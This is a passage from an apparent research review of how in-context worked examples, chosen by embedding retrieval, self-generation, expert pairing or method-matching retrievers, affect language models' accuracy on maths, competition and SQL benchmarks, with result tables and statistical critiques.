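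They compared this with retrieval on GSM8K, using four OpenAI models in order of increasing strength. The retrieved examples were the five training problems whose Sentence-BERT embeddings were closest to the question's, with their human-written solutions. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Examples | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
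| None, with "think step by step" | 2 | 6 | 22 | 50 |
| Five fixed | 2 | 10 | 43 | 54 |
| Five retrieved | 3 | 11 | 47 | 57 |
| Five self-generated | 2 | 9 | 48 | 61 |

Retrieved examples beat fixed ones at every model size, by 1 to 4 points. They also did better than self-generated examples for the two weaker models, but worse for the two stronger ones. Yasunaga and colleagues explain that weak models cannot write valid examples, whereas strong ones can draw on all their training data. But the advantage of retrieval for the weaker models was only one or two points, and those models solved at most 11 percent of the problems. The davinci models also received a demonstration of how to write examples.

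On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems harder than those in GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 33.9 percent zero-shot, 34.9 percent with five fixed examples and 37.3 percent with self-generated ones. Yasunaga and colleagues report no score for retrieved examples on MATH, though retrieval might have helped more there because the problems cover many more methods than GSM8K.

On programming problems from the Codeforces website, they had the model write a short tutorial on the relevant algorithm before writing its examples. With the tutorial and examples, GPT-4 solved 37 percent of the problems in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 32 percent with examples alone. The tutorial also changed which examples the model wrote. One problem asks where to cut a sequence of ones and twos so that both parts have the same product. Without a tutorial, the models tended to write examples about palindromic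 sequences, which only look similar. After naming the algorithm, GPT-3.5 wrote examples about products. A model recalling problems can thus produce ones that are only superficially similar, just as a retriever can.

Yasunaga and colleagues checked 50 problems that their method solved and 50 that it did not. The model solved 15 of the first group even though its examples were irrelevant or had wrong solutions. In 28 of the failures, the examples were relevant and correct. Yasunaga and colleagues attributed 12 of these failures to a gap between the examples and the new problem, which was often harder, and 8 to following an example too closely. Many students in Novick and Holyoak's experiments similarly had the right procedure but could not adapt it.

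Writing examples also gives the solver more text to work in before it answers. *Not the Example, but the Process* (2026) attributes the improvement to the process of generating examples rather than to the examples themselves. But Yasunaga and colleagues got comparable results when they generated the examples separately and supplied them in a new prompt, which suggests that the examples themselves had some value.

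### Relevant examples and correct examples

*Relevant or Random* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-generated examples need to be relevant. Before solving each new problem, GPT-3.5 had to write relevant problems, random mathematics problems or random biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. It wrote five examples for GSM8K and three for MATH. Each score is an average over three samples of 500 problems.

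Relevant examples gave the lowest scores on both GSM8K (71.5 percent) and MATH (33.3 percent). Random mathematics examples gave 75.1 and 36.3 percent, and biology examples gave 75.3 and 34.6 percent. On five tests of logic, time and word order, however, relevant examples had the highest average, 63.2 percent.

Qin and colleagues checked by hand 50 relevant and 50 random examples that GPT-3.5 had written for MATH, and found that it had solved 62 percent of the relevant ones correctly and 86 percent of the random ones, probably because a problem resembling a hard problem is usually hard as well. They then put GPT-3.5's examples into a new prompt and changed only the answers.

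| Answers in the examples | GSM8K, relevant | GSM8K, random mathematics | MATH, relevant | MATH, random mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 71.2 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4's, mostly correct | 75.2 | 75.6 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Random numbers | 70.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 37.8 |

Qin and colleagues' results on MATH suggest that both the relevance and the correctness of examples matter, although they conclude that only correctness does. With GPT-4's answers, relevant examples scored 4.4 points higher than random ones, or 22 problems out of 500. The better answers raised the score by 7.4 points with relevant examples but by only 0.8 with random ones. Errors therefore did the most harm in the examples closest to the query, as they had in the Auto-CoT experiments. On GSM8K relevance made no difference, perhaps because GPT-3.5 could already apply the few methods that primary-school problems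 need.

It is less clear that correct final answers helped. Replacing the answers with random numbers lowered scores by at most 3.6 points, far less than GPT-3's scores fell when Zhang and colleagues shuffled its answers. If GPT-4's answers came with GPT-4's reasoning, the solver may have benefited mainly from better explanations.

Qin and colleagues also tried fixed sets of examples that they had checked by hand. Accuracy on GSM8K was 77.9 percent with five biology questions and their correct answers, higher than with five mathematics problems (75.7 percent) or any kind of self-generated example. These questions could not have supplied a method for arithmetic. The comparison had no zero-shot arm, so it is unknown whether the biology examples raised accuracy or only lowered it less than the other examples did.

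### Smaller gains with newer models

By 2025, even good examples no longer helped many models on these datasets. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested recent open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series with up to 72 billion parameters, on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. They chose eight examples by similarity, at random, or by one of five methods that also use criteria such as diversity and complexity. In most cases, accuracy with examples was the same as or lower than zero-shot accuracy. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, and on MATH nearly every selection method did worse than using no examples.

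Cheng and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring GSM8K, which takes the last number in the output as the answer. In zero-shot tests, models often put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the evaluation programs sometimes picked out the wrong number. Examples showed the models a closing phrase that the programs could read, so the examples appeared to improve reasoning when they had only changed the layout. They corrected the scoring before comparing the selection methods.

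The larger models seem not to have used the examples. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the words in them with "XXX", the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. Older or very small models, such as LLaMA2-7B and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, still gained significantly from examples. Better-written examples also helped somewhat. With six solutions by the stronger model Qwen2.5-Max, the 72-billion-parameter model beat its zero-shot score on MATH. The problems mostly required methods the models had already learned, so these tests do not measure how much examples help with unfamiliar methods.

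In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval with much longer prompts, giving five Llama and Qwen models up to 128 worked solutions at a time. They used Qwen3-Embedding-4B to rank the training questions by cosine similarity, then compared the most similar ones with the least similar ones and with an unselected set. The most similar examples worked best for sorting bank customers' messages by type, but they consistently did worse than the least similar examples or the unselected set on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories.

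Chung and colleagues explain that questions with similar wording may need different strategies, so their solutions give the model conflicting guidance. Lack of variety could also be responsible, since a hundred near neighbours cover fewer methods than a hundred unselected problems. On the reasoning tasks, reordering the same examples changed the scores more as the number of examples grew. If a study tries only one order per selection method, a difference in scores may therefore come from the order rather than the selection.

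They also report that self-generated examples work best for weaker models, the opposite of what Yasunaga and colleagues found. The two results may be compatible, because even the weakest model in the newer study is much stronger than text-curie-001 and can write usable solutions.

Retrieving examples by similarity has also given mixed results with images. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) compares examples retrieved by image and question similarity with random ones on six datasets. Retrieval helped ordinary models on three of the datasets, but reasoning models consistently did better with random examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models scored lower with worked examples than with none.

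In Roy's optimization study, by contrast, up to three retrieved problems improved the accuracy of Qwen 3 30B Instruct on every test set. One reason for the difference may be that the task requires a working program in a specialized library. A retrieved script shows how to define variables, call the library and print the result, but a script for an unrelated problem would show much of this too. Roy did not test random scripts or report how often the gate rejected the retrieved problems.

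### What a higher score can mean

The choice of comparison affects how large the benefit of retrieval looks. Let p₀ be the chance that a random example shares the new problem's method, and suppose that the gain g from a same-method example and the loss h from any other are the same for random and retrieved examples. The difference in accuracy between the two is then

(p − p₀)(g + h)

In the earlier illustration, p was 0.3, g was 10 points and h was 3 points, so retrieval raised accuracy by 0.9 points over zero-shot. If p₀ is 0.05, random examples lower accuracy by 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35 points. Retrieval then beats random choice by 3.25 points, but a researcher would need a zero-shot arm to see that 2.35 of those points come from the harm done by random examples.

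In a narrow collection, where most problems use the same few methods, p₀ is almost as high as p, so retrieved and random examples give similar scores even when both help a great deal. This may be why retrieval added so little on GSM8K in 2022.

A gain over both zero-shot prompting and random examples does not show that the solver transferred a method. Random worked solutions have the same layout as retrieved ones, so comparing the two largely rules out format as the cause. But retrieved examples also tend to share the query's topic, and with it the formulas and facts needed to solve it, as in the problem about the car.

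Copying is harder to rule out. In the potato case, GPT-3 repeated the steps of a nearly identical problem and got the wrong answer. If the stored solutions had been correct, the same copying would have given the right answer and counted as a success for retrieval. Separating the test problems from the store by date removes only some of these cases, because an older problem can still be a close variant of a newer one. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving* (2025) uses this kind of split, with 390 Olympiad-level problems from 2019 to 2021 for testing and 2,662 earlier ones in the store.

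All of these scores also mix retrieved examples that use the same method as the query with examples that don't. GitOfThoughts tries to separate the two in a 500-problem comparison.

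## Experiments that control how the example relates to the problem

Several groups have chosen the examples themselves to separate those that share the new problem's method from those that don't. Their examples range from copies of the new problem to problems that share only its subject.

### Retrieval on 500 competition problems

Shekar and colleagues built GitOfThoughts, a system that saves a language model's reasoning in git, the version-control software programmers use. They also tested whether solutions to earlier problems make a model more accurate on new ones. In their largest test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, attempted 500 problems from MATH. The store of earlier problems held 2,000 other MATH problems with worked solutions, and the embedding model was MiniLM, a small model from the Sentence-BERT family.

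| What the solver received | Accuracy (%) | Change from zero-shot | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.6 | | |
| Three fixed examples | 67.0 | +0.4 | −2.4 to +3.4 |
| Three retrieved by embedding | 68.2 | +1.6 | −1.4 to +4.6 |
| The same, from the problem's own subject only | 66.2 | −0.4 | −3.6 to +2.8 |
| The same, with answers but no solutions | 67.6 | +1.0 | −2.2 to +4.2 |
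| The same, with a general lesson and no answer | 66.2 | −0.4 | −3.4 to +2.6 |
| No examples, majority vote over five attempts | 70.0 | +3.4 | +0.6 to +6.2 |

The solver got eight more problems right with retrieved examples than without them, but the interval for this difference includes zero, so chance could explain it. Only majority voting, which takes the most common of five answers, has an interval that excludes zero. It beat retrieval by nine problems, too few to show that voting is the better method, and it needs five attempts per problem.

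Full solutions helped barely more than answers alone, which suggests that the solver took little from the steps. But the retrieved problems had cosine similarities of only about 0.1 to 0.5 with the new ones, and many may have needed a different method. A low p, a low g or both could therefore explain the result.

General lessons have done no better elsewhere. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), a model extracted knowledge from 64 mathematics problems, but accuracy on 250 others was no higher with that knowledge than without it. The same procedure did help in a text game, where the hidden rules stay the same across maps.

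### From identical examples to unrelated ones

To raise p to 1, Shekar and colleagues placed one chosen worked solution in the prompt for each of 200 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH. They also ran a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same-method examples come from a separate run with 196 of the problems. The table gives changes from zero-shot in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

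| Example | Mean cosine | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem | 1.00 | +12.0 (+6.0 to +18.0) | +28.5 (+22.0 to +35.0) |
| A paraphrase of it | 0.95 | +13.5 (+7.0 to +20.0) | +22.5 (+16.5 to +29.0) |
| Same method, different numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.5) | −3.6 (−8.7 to +1.5) |
| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 (−7.5 to +2.5) | +0.5 (−5.0 to +6.0) |
| Unrelated | 0.12 | −2.5 (−7.0 to +2.0) | +1.0 (−4.0 to +6.0) |

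For the trains query, a same-method example of this kind might be a problem about two other trains 450 km apart, which is much closer to the query than the pump problem is. Even so, these examples did not help. Their answers differed from the query's correct answer in more than 95 percent of cases, so the solver could not copy them. Shekar and colleagues conclude that the models were finding an answer in the example rather than learning a method from it.

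The test was large enough to show that an average gain of several points is unlikely for these solvers, since both intervals end at +1.5. If the same holds for the 500-problem test, a better retriever would not have helped, because g was close to zero. Before running the 32B model, Shekar and colleagues had also fixed the rule for deciding whether it showed method transfer.

However, the 7B model used examples poorly in general. With the exact solution in its prompt, it answered only 65 percent of the problems correctly. The 32B model reached 86 percent with the same help but still gained nothing from same-method examples. Both models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and Shekar and colleagues say that their result does not cover frontier models. They also do not explain how they established that two problems share a method.

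The solvers may also have been able to use the methods without an example. Majority voting can help only if a solver reaches the right answer on some of its attempts, so its success suggests that many of the 7B model's errors were mistakes in carrying out a method it could already use. An example showing that method would not prevent those mistakes.

### Similar wording or reusable steps

Shekar and colleagues argue that a stored solution reliably helps when the cosine similarity is above about 0.8 and has no measurable effect below that. But every example in the two rows of the table where examples helped also has the same answer as the new problem, and almost none of the same-method examples do. The experiment therefore cannot show whether similarity matters or having an answer the model can copy. Separating the two would take examples with very similar wording and a different answer, or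 with very different wording and the same answer.

The figure of 0.8 is also imprecise. When Shekar and colleagues pooled the results by cosine similarity, only the group at 0.85 and above showed a clear gain. A different embedding model would give different cosines for the same pairs, so developers would need to retest the number before using it as a cutoff.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the first of the missing combinations. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds made small edits to 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, producing two new versions of each. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one, and both versions have a different answer from the original. Huang and colleagues then gave models the original problem and its solution as an example.

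Seeing the original solved problem helped nearly all models on the simple versions, even though its answer was wrong for the new problem. On the hard versions, it could mislead them into applying a method that no longer worked. A highly similar example can therefore help even when its answer can't be copied, but it can do harm when the new problem needs a different method.

A cosine threshold would not separate the simple versions, where the original's method still applies, from the hard ones, where it doesn't. Huang and colleagues used each new version to search the 279 originals by embedding. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right original) was 0.995 for the simple versions and 0.986 for the hard ones, so the retriever almost always put the right original first.

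One of the hard versions makes only a small edit to the original problem, which is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the probability is 1/12. In the new version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten can present second, with the two neighbours first and third in either order, which gives 20 successes and a probability of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the new version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of those failures it reduced the problem to the original, which was not in its prompt.

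A stronger model can follow a procedure with new numbers very reliably. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 60 kinds of calculation from five sciences. In one, the model receives temperature readings from a cooling object and must infer the surrounding temperature and the rate of cooling, then predict when the object will reach a given temperature. Without examples, the model's accuracy across all 60 tasks was 73.2 percent. In a control experiment, worked examples of the same task brought accuracy to between 98.6 and 99.7 percent. Accuracy was lower with worked examples of sibling tasks.

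Examples without steps had a very different effect. In their main experiment, Jang and colleagues supplied ten examples that gave only the data and the answer, generated by the formula that the new question required. Accuracy in economics fell from 88.3 to 72.7 percent with ten examples, and to 76.4 percent with just one. In geoscience, where GPT-5.2 often applied the right formula with the wrong convention, accuracy rose from 55.3 to 68.7 percent.

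In one economics question, GPT-5.2 had to find the benefit to consumers in a market with two competing firms. Without examples, it derived the formula and got the correct answer, 1,481.5. With the ten examples, it worked out the quantity sold, 66.7, and then interpolated between two of the examples, one with a quantity of 60 and a benefit of 1,216.5, the other with a quantity of 70 and a benefit of 1,706.5. This gave 1,544.8. The mistake resembles the weighted average that Han and colleagues' theory predicts, applied to the examples' final answers.

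Correct examples can also make a model less accurate on mathematics word problems. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the questions in examples while keeping each example a correct case of the same task. This sometimes lowered accuracy substantially, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of altered examples. The same-method examples in the GitOfThoughts test may therefore have done some real harm, although their negative figures could also be due to chance.

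### Olympiad problems paired by experts

In all of these tests, the most useful examples were very close to the new problem. MathNet-RAG, the third part of the MathNet collection, requires a larger step from the example to the new problem. Wen and colleagues used the 35 olympiad problems that experts had paired by resonance, meaning a shared idea. Many of the tasks require a proof, so there is often no final answer to copy.

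One pair concerns products of consecutive integers. The first problem, from a 2014 Chinese selection test, is to show that no positive integers x and y satisfy

(x + 1)(x + 2) ⋯ (x + 2014) = (y + 1)(y + 2) ⋯ (y + 4028)

In the second problem, from Russia in 2009, one person multiplies a billion consecutive natural numbers and another multiplies two million. The task is to prove that their products differ.

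One step works in both problems, so a solver could carry it over from one solution to the other. In the Chinese problem, the product of 4,028 consecutive integers contains at least 4,019 factors of 2. Among the 2,014 integers on the other side, all but the one with the most factors of 2 contain at most 2,004 between them. If the products were equal, that remaining integer would need at least 2,015 factors of 2, which would make it enormous. The same count in the Russian problem requires an integer with about 998 million factors of 2. Finishing the proof probably takes more than changing the numbers, because one product is twice as long as the other in the Chinese problem and 500 times as long in the Russian one.

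Other pairs have less in common. In one, the target problem is to prove that infinitely many primes divide numbers of the form 2ⁿ + P(n), where P is a polynomial with integer coefficients. The paired example is to prove the same for a sequence that grows very slowly and repeats no number more than 5,000 times. Its solution assumes that only finitely many primes occur, then shows that there are too few products of those primes to fill the sequence. The same count gives no contradiction for 2ⁿ + P(n), which grows so fast that there are generally more than enough such products. The two problems share a goal and an opening assumption but differ in the decisive step, so an expert pair in this test does not always provide an example with the right method.

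Wen and colleagues gave seven models the target problem alone, with one problem retrieved by gemini-embedding-001, or with the expert-paired problem. Each example came with its official solution. Volunteers, mostly former olympiad medallists and team leaders, graded the models' answers. The table shows the models' scores in percent, with standard errors.

| Model | No example | Retrieved by embedding | Paired by experts |
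|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8 ± 6.1 | 89.5 ± 5.2 | 97.3 ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1 ± 5.3 | 92.9 ± 4.3 | 87.5 ± 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 ± 7.1 | 75.2 ± 7.3 | 86.6 ± 5.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.4 ± 7.3 | 83.8 ± 6.2 | 83.2 ± 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 ± 8.4 | 55.5 ± 8.4 | 52.4 ± 8.4 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 45.2 ± 8.4 | 54.6 ± 8.4 | 47.6 ± 8.4 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15.1 ± 6.1 | 14.3 ± 5.9 | 16.7 ± 6.3 |
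| Average | 61.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and GPT-5 scored best with the examples the experts chose, as one would expect if methods transfer from example to problem. But four of the seven models scored higher with the examples the embedding model chose than with the experts' examples, and the two averages differ by less than a point. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the embedding model retrieved the expert's choice or another problem with the same idea, so the scores for retrieved examples do not separate p from g.

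### How far 35 problems and five graders can be trusted

With 35 problems, each is worth almost three points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's gain of 12.5 points equals between four and five problems, and GPT-5's gain of 9.8 points equals between three and four. If the settings are treated as independent samples, these gains are about 1.9 and 1.1 times their standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Comparing the settings problem by problem might be more precise, since they all use the same problems, but Wen and colleagues do not report this comparison. Averaging over seven models does not remove the uncertainty, because an unusual set of 35 problems would affect every model.

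The GitOfThoughts study shows that a gain measured on a sample of this size can nearly disappear in a larger test. In an early test with 40 science questions, accuracy rose by 15 points when the solver could search its past lessons in git. Shekar and colleagues repeated the test with 98 questions before reporting it, and the gain shrank to 1 point.

The results also depend on who does the grading. Wen and colleagues had four language models grade the work as well. These are the averages over the seven solvers for each grader:

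| Grader | No example | Retrieved by embedding | Paired by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 61.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| Llama 4 | 81.5 | 77.2 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 51.9 | 58.1 |
| Average of the four models | 62.2 | 60.5 | 65.4 |

The model graders' scores for individual solvers differ widely. Without an example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.2 percent under Llama 4's grading and 31.4 percent under GPT-4.1's. GPT-5's gain from expert pairs disappears under model grading, where its average score falls from 87.1 to 85.8 percent.

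Whether embedding retrieval helped also depends on the grader. Human grading shows a gain of 4.7 points, while grading by Llama 4 shows a loss of 4.3. The benefit of expert pairs is more consistent, since all five graders' averages are higher with them than without an example, by 2.4 to 5.4 points. The graders judged the same solvers on the same 35 problems, so their results are not independent, but their agreement makes it less likely that the benefit comes from how one grader scores.

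MathNet-RAG has no condition in which the example is an unrelated olympiad problem, so some of the benefit may come from the example showing what a complete proof looks like. Some solvers' training data may also have included these old competition problems.

### Training on a shared approach

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that varies topic and approach separately, but it changes the model's weights. It combines two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two approaches, invariant reasoning and double counting, to give four groups of 500 problems. Invariant reasoning looks for a quantity that stays the same throughout a process, and double counting counts one collection in two ways.

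To test a model on probability problems that call for an invariant, Goudarzi and colleagues trained one copy on combinatorics problems with invariants (same approach, different topic) and another on probability problems with double counting (same topic, different approach). They repeated this with each of the four combinations of topic and approach as the test group. Every group therefore serves once as the same-approach source and once as the same-topic source, so a group with generally better training problems cannot favor either condition in the average.

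A language model wrote the problems. To check that each problem called for its intended approach, the same model solved it eight more times without being told which approach to use, and three other models had to agree on which approach the solutions took. Five small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, were each trained on 450 worked solutions at a time.

Same-approach training gave higher accuracy for every model and every test group. The average advantage was 10.8 percentage points, ranging from 8.2 to 16.2 across models. It was 14.3 points on a second set of 800 number theory and geometry problems, which used two other approaches. One was to count the unwanted cases and subtract them, and the other was the pigeonhole principle, by which if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two objects.

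Four of the five models improved with both kinds of training, but far more with same-approach training than with same-topic training. In the first design, their average gains over the untrained model were roughly 11 to 17 points with the same approach and 2 to 7 with the same topic. The fifth model, Qwen3-4B, gained 9.9 points with the same approach and lost 6.3 with the same topic. Some untrained models solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems in a group, so part of their gain probably came from learning to present an answer properly. Both kinds of training teach this, so it should not create a large difference between them.

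Goudarzi and colleagues used a Qwen3 embedding model to find each problem's nearest neighbour outside its own group. Averaged over the four groups in the first design, the neighbour shared the problem's topic but not its approach 57 percent of the time, and its approach but not its topic 42 percent of the time. An embedding retriever that searched these other groups would therefore favour examples that shared only the topic, which helped less in training.

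This is strong evidence that models can carry a method from one topic to another, but these models learned it from three passes through hundreds of worked solutions, while a solver prompted with a similar problem may see only one. When Goudarzi and colleagues increased the number of training solutions from 150 to 450, the average gain from the same approach rose from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from the same topic stayed around 2. They did not test these problems as in-context examples. They do cite work by Didolkar and others, who found that examples matched by skill worked better in prompts than examples matched by topic, and by Guo and others, who found differences between what prompting and training transfer.

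### Correct strategies that a model cannot carry out

A suitable method may also fail because the solver cannot carry it out. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Liang, Sun and colleagues distinguish how often a strategy appears in correct solutions from how well it works as a hint for a particular model. They collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. They extracted a few short strategies from each solution, such as introducing coordinates or looking for similar triangles, and gave two small reasoning models one strategy at a time as a hint.

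Strategies common in correct solutions were often not the most effective hints. Advice to split a problem into cases or set up coordinates tended to work better when it came from a model's solution, particularly in geometry, while advice about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when it came from a person's. Liang and colleagues suggest that human solutions often leave steps implicit. A reader who can fill in those steps gets a short route to the answer, but a weaker model may recognize the idea and still get stuck.

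They score a strategy for a problem by letting the solver try it three times and computing

(1 + number of correct attempts) / (2 + number of attempts)

Two correct attempts out of three give a score of 3/5 = 0.6, and no correct attempts give 1/5 = 0.2. The added constants keep a few lucky or unlucky attempts from producing a score of 1 or 0. The score does not subtract the solver's success rate without a hint, so any strategy does well on an easy problem. The score is more informative for comparing strategies on the same problem.

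For a new problem, their system predicts this score for each strategy from its similarity to the problem, its record on related problems and its source. It then shows the solver up to five of the most promising strategies. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, on AIME 2025, an American competition for strong high-school students.

| What the solver received | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
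|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Strategies chosen by embedding similarity | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Strategies from models' solutions | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Strategies from people's solutions | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Strategies chosen by predicted success | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Nothing, with a vote over eight attempts | 72.0 | 74.3 |

Choosing examples by embedding similarity again added almost nothing, while choosing them by predicted success added 6.7 and 4.0 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so these gains correspond to about two problems and one problem, respectively. Voting did nearly as well on the larger model without any stored solutions, but it needed eight attempts.

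Giving Qwen3-14B one full worked example, chosen by semantic similarity, was no better than giving it none. Its score changed by +0.2 points on the researchers' own problems, −0.3 on AIME 2025 and +0.4 on Apex, a set that even strong models mostly fail. Strategies taken from human solutions raised each of these scores by about 2 points. This may be because a short hint leaves the model free to work out its own steps, while a full solution also contains details that don't fit the new problem.

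The mismatch shrinks with stronger models but does not vanish. Liang and colleagues put how common a strategy is and how well it works as advice on the same scale, then measured the average gap between the two. The gap fell from 0.238 for a 7-billion-parameter model to 0.173 for GPT-5.1. g depends on both the example and the solver, and a retriever that maximizes p for one solver may still choose poorly for another.

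### Why the results differ

Much of the evidence from prompts fits the idea that an example helps more when the solver can reuse more of its steps. In the simple versions of MATH-Perturb and in GPT-5.2's worked examples of the same task, the solver can reuse nearly every step with new numbers. The same-method problems in the GitOfThoughts test were separate problems with less similar text. Their steps probably needed more adaptation, which Novick and Holyoak's students also found hard. The difference in results may also be partly due to the solvers, since GPT-5.2 is much more capable than the two Qwen models.

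Reusing steps does not explain the fine-tuning results, because those models were given no worked solution during the test and the topic had changed. They must have learned something more general. The obstacle in a prompt may be that one example does not show which features belong to the method and which to the particular problem. Several hundred examples with varied details make that distinction easier to learn, much as comparing two stories helped people form a schema.

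Problem difficulty also matters. On MATH, a solver that knows the usual methods has little to gain from seeing one again, whereas finding the idea is often the main task in an olympiad problem. This could explain why expert pairs helped slightly on average and same-method examples on MATH did not. But the gain did not consistently rise or fall with the solvers' ability. Of the two strongest solvers under human grading, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale improved with expert pairs and Gemini 3 Pro did not, though 35 problems are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

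A more decisive experiment would use a few hundred problems that have answers a program can check and that a strong solver fails on over many attempts, so that voting among its answers would not be enough to solve them. Each prompt would include a worked solution that shares only its method with the problem, only its topic, or neither. If only the solutions with the same method helped, neither copying nor format could easily explain the gain. None of the experiments with in-context examples described here combines these conditions.

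## Retrievers built to match methods instead of wording

Several groups have tried to improve embedding retrieval by building retrievers that look for problems with the same solution method. Their experiments also help show what was wrong with plain retrieval. As in the comparison of retrieved with random examples, replacing only the retriever should change the solver's accuracy by the increase in p, multiplied by (g + h). A clear gain suggests that the old retriever was missing useful examples and that the solver could use them, unless the new retriever also picks examples that are better for every problem. If accuracy stays the same, either the new retriever finds no more same-method problems or the solver gains little from them.

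### Embedding a description of the skills

The simplest approach is to give the embedding model an instruction describing what to match. Georgiev and colleagues wrote one for finding documents with the same logical steps, regardless of variables or phrasing. The embedding model still has to infer those steps from the problem's wording. *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* (An, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to write out the steps first.

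Their method, Skill-KNN, is mainly for text-to-SQL tasks, in which a model translates a question into the database query language SQL. They described the skills needed for 16 questions by hand, and GPT-3.5 used these as examples to describe the skills for every other stored question and each new one. For a question about how many different colleges a football team's players came from, the description is to join two tables and count the distinct values in a column. The same description would also fit a question about nurses and hospitals. Sentence-BERT embeds the descriptions instead of the questions, and the retriever picks the four stored questions whose descriptions are closest to the new question's description.

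The main test, Spider, has 1,034 questions about databases that are not in the store. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the solver's SQL returned the right result.

| Solver | Random examples | Questions embedded | Descriptions embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-002 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 81.3 |

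The last two columns use the same embedding model, so the difference comes from the text it encodes. Selecting by embeddings of the questions was barely better than random selection for two solvers and worse than random for the other two.

The gain was much smaller on mathematics. With an older OpenAI model on GSM8K, accuracy was 69.1 percent with random examples, 69.9 with examples retrieved by embedding the questions, and 71.0 with examples retrieved by embedding descriptions. The difference between the last two is about 15 of 1,319 questions. In a later comparison in *GraphIC* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Skill-KNN scored slightly lower than random selection on GSM8K with both Llama-3.1-8B (77.6 against 78.9) and GPT-4o-mini (92.3 against 92.9). SQL has a limited set of operations that a description can name exactly, and an example also shows the solver how to write them. GSM8K problems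 need only a few methods, which random examples often use and most solvers already know.

### Training on equations of the same form

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Analogy*, changed the embedding model. They define a word problem's computational graph as the equation that solves it, with placeholders for the numbers. In one problem, an apprentice makes 48 parts an hour and needs 5 hours to make what the master makes in 4. The master's rate is 48 × 5 / 4, so the graph is a × b / c. Two problems match if they have the same graph, whatever their stories.

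The solution to the trains query is 300 / (60 + 90), which has the form a / (b + c). The pump problem's solution has the same form whether the tank holds 300 or 450 litres. The solution to the average-speed problem, 2 × 300 / (300/60 + 300/90), has a different form.

Yang and colleagues trained BGE, a general-purpose embedding model, with a contrastive loss and a temperature of 0.05. The non-matching texts are the other problems in a batch of 16. Suppose that a batch holds just the trains query, the pump problem as its match and the average-speed problem, with the invented cosines of 0.11 and 0.78. The loss is

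−log [ exp(0.11/0.05) / (exp(0.11/0.05) + exp(0.78/0.05)) ] ≈ 13.4

Training reduces the loss by raising the first cosine and lowering the second. If the encoder gave the method the weight it used to give the story, the two cosines would swap values, the loss would fall almost to zero, and the pump problem would rank first. In practice, the average-speed problem would rarely be in the same batch as the trains query, so the encoder would have to learn the distinction between method and story from other problems.

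About 5,000 problems from Math23k, a Chinese collection, were enough for training, and adding more did not improve results. The solvers were Qwen and Llama models with eight examples in the prompt. The scores are averages across six collections of word problems.

| Solver's parameters | Random examples | BGE before training | BGE after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.6 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
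| 1–1.5 billion | 27.6 | 40.7 | 47.1 |
| 3 billion | 52.7 | 57.6 | 60.8 |
| 7–8 billion | 59.7 | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| 70–72 billion | 66.3 | 72.8 | 74.4 |

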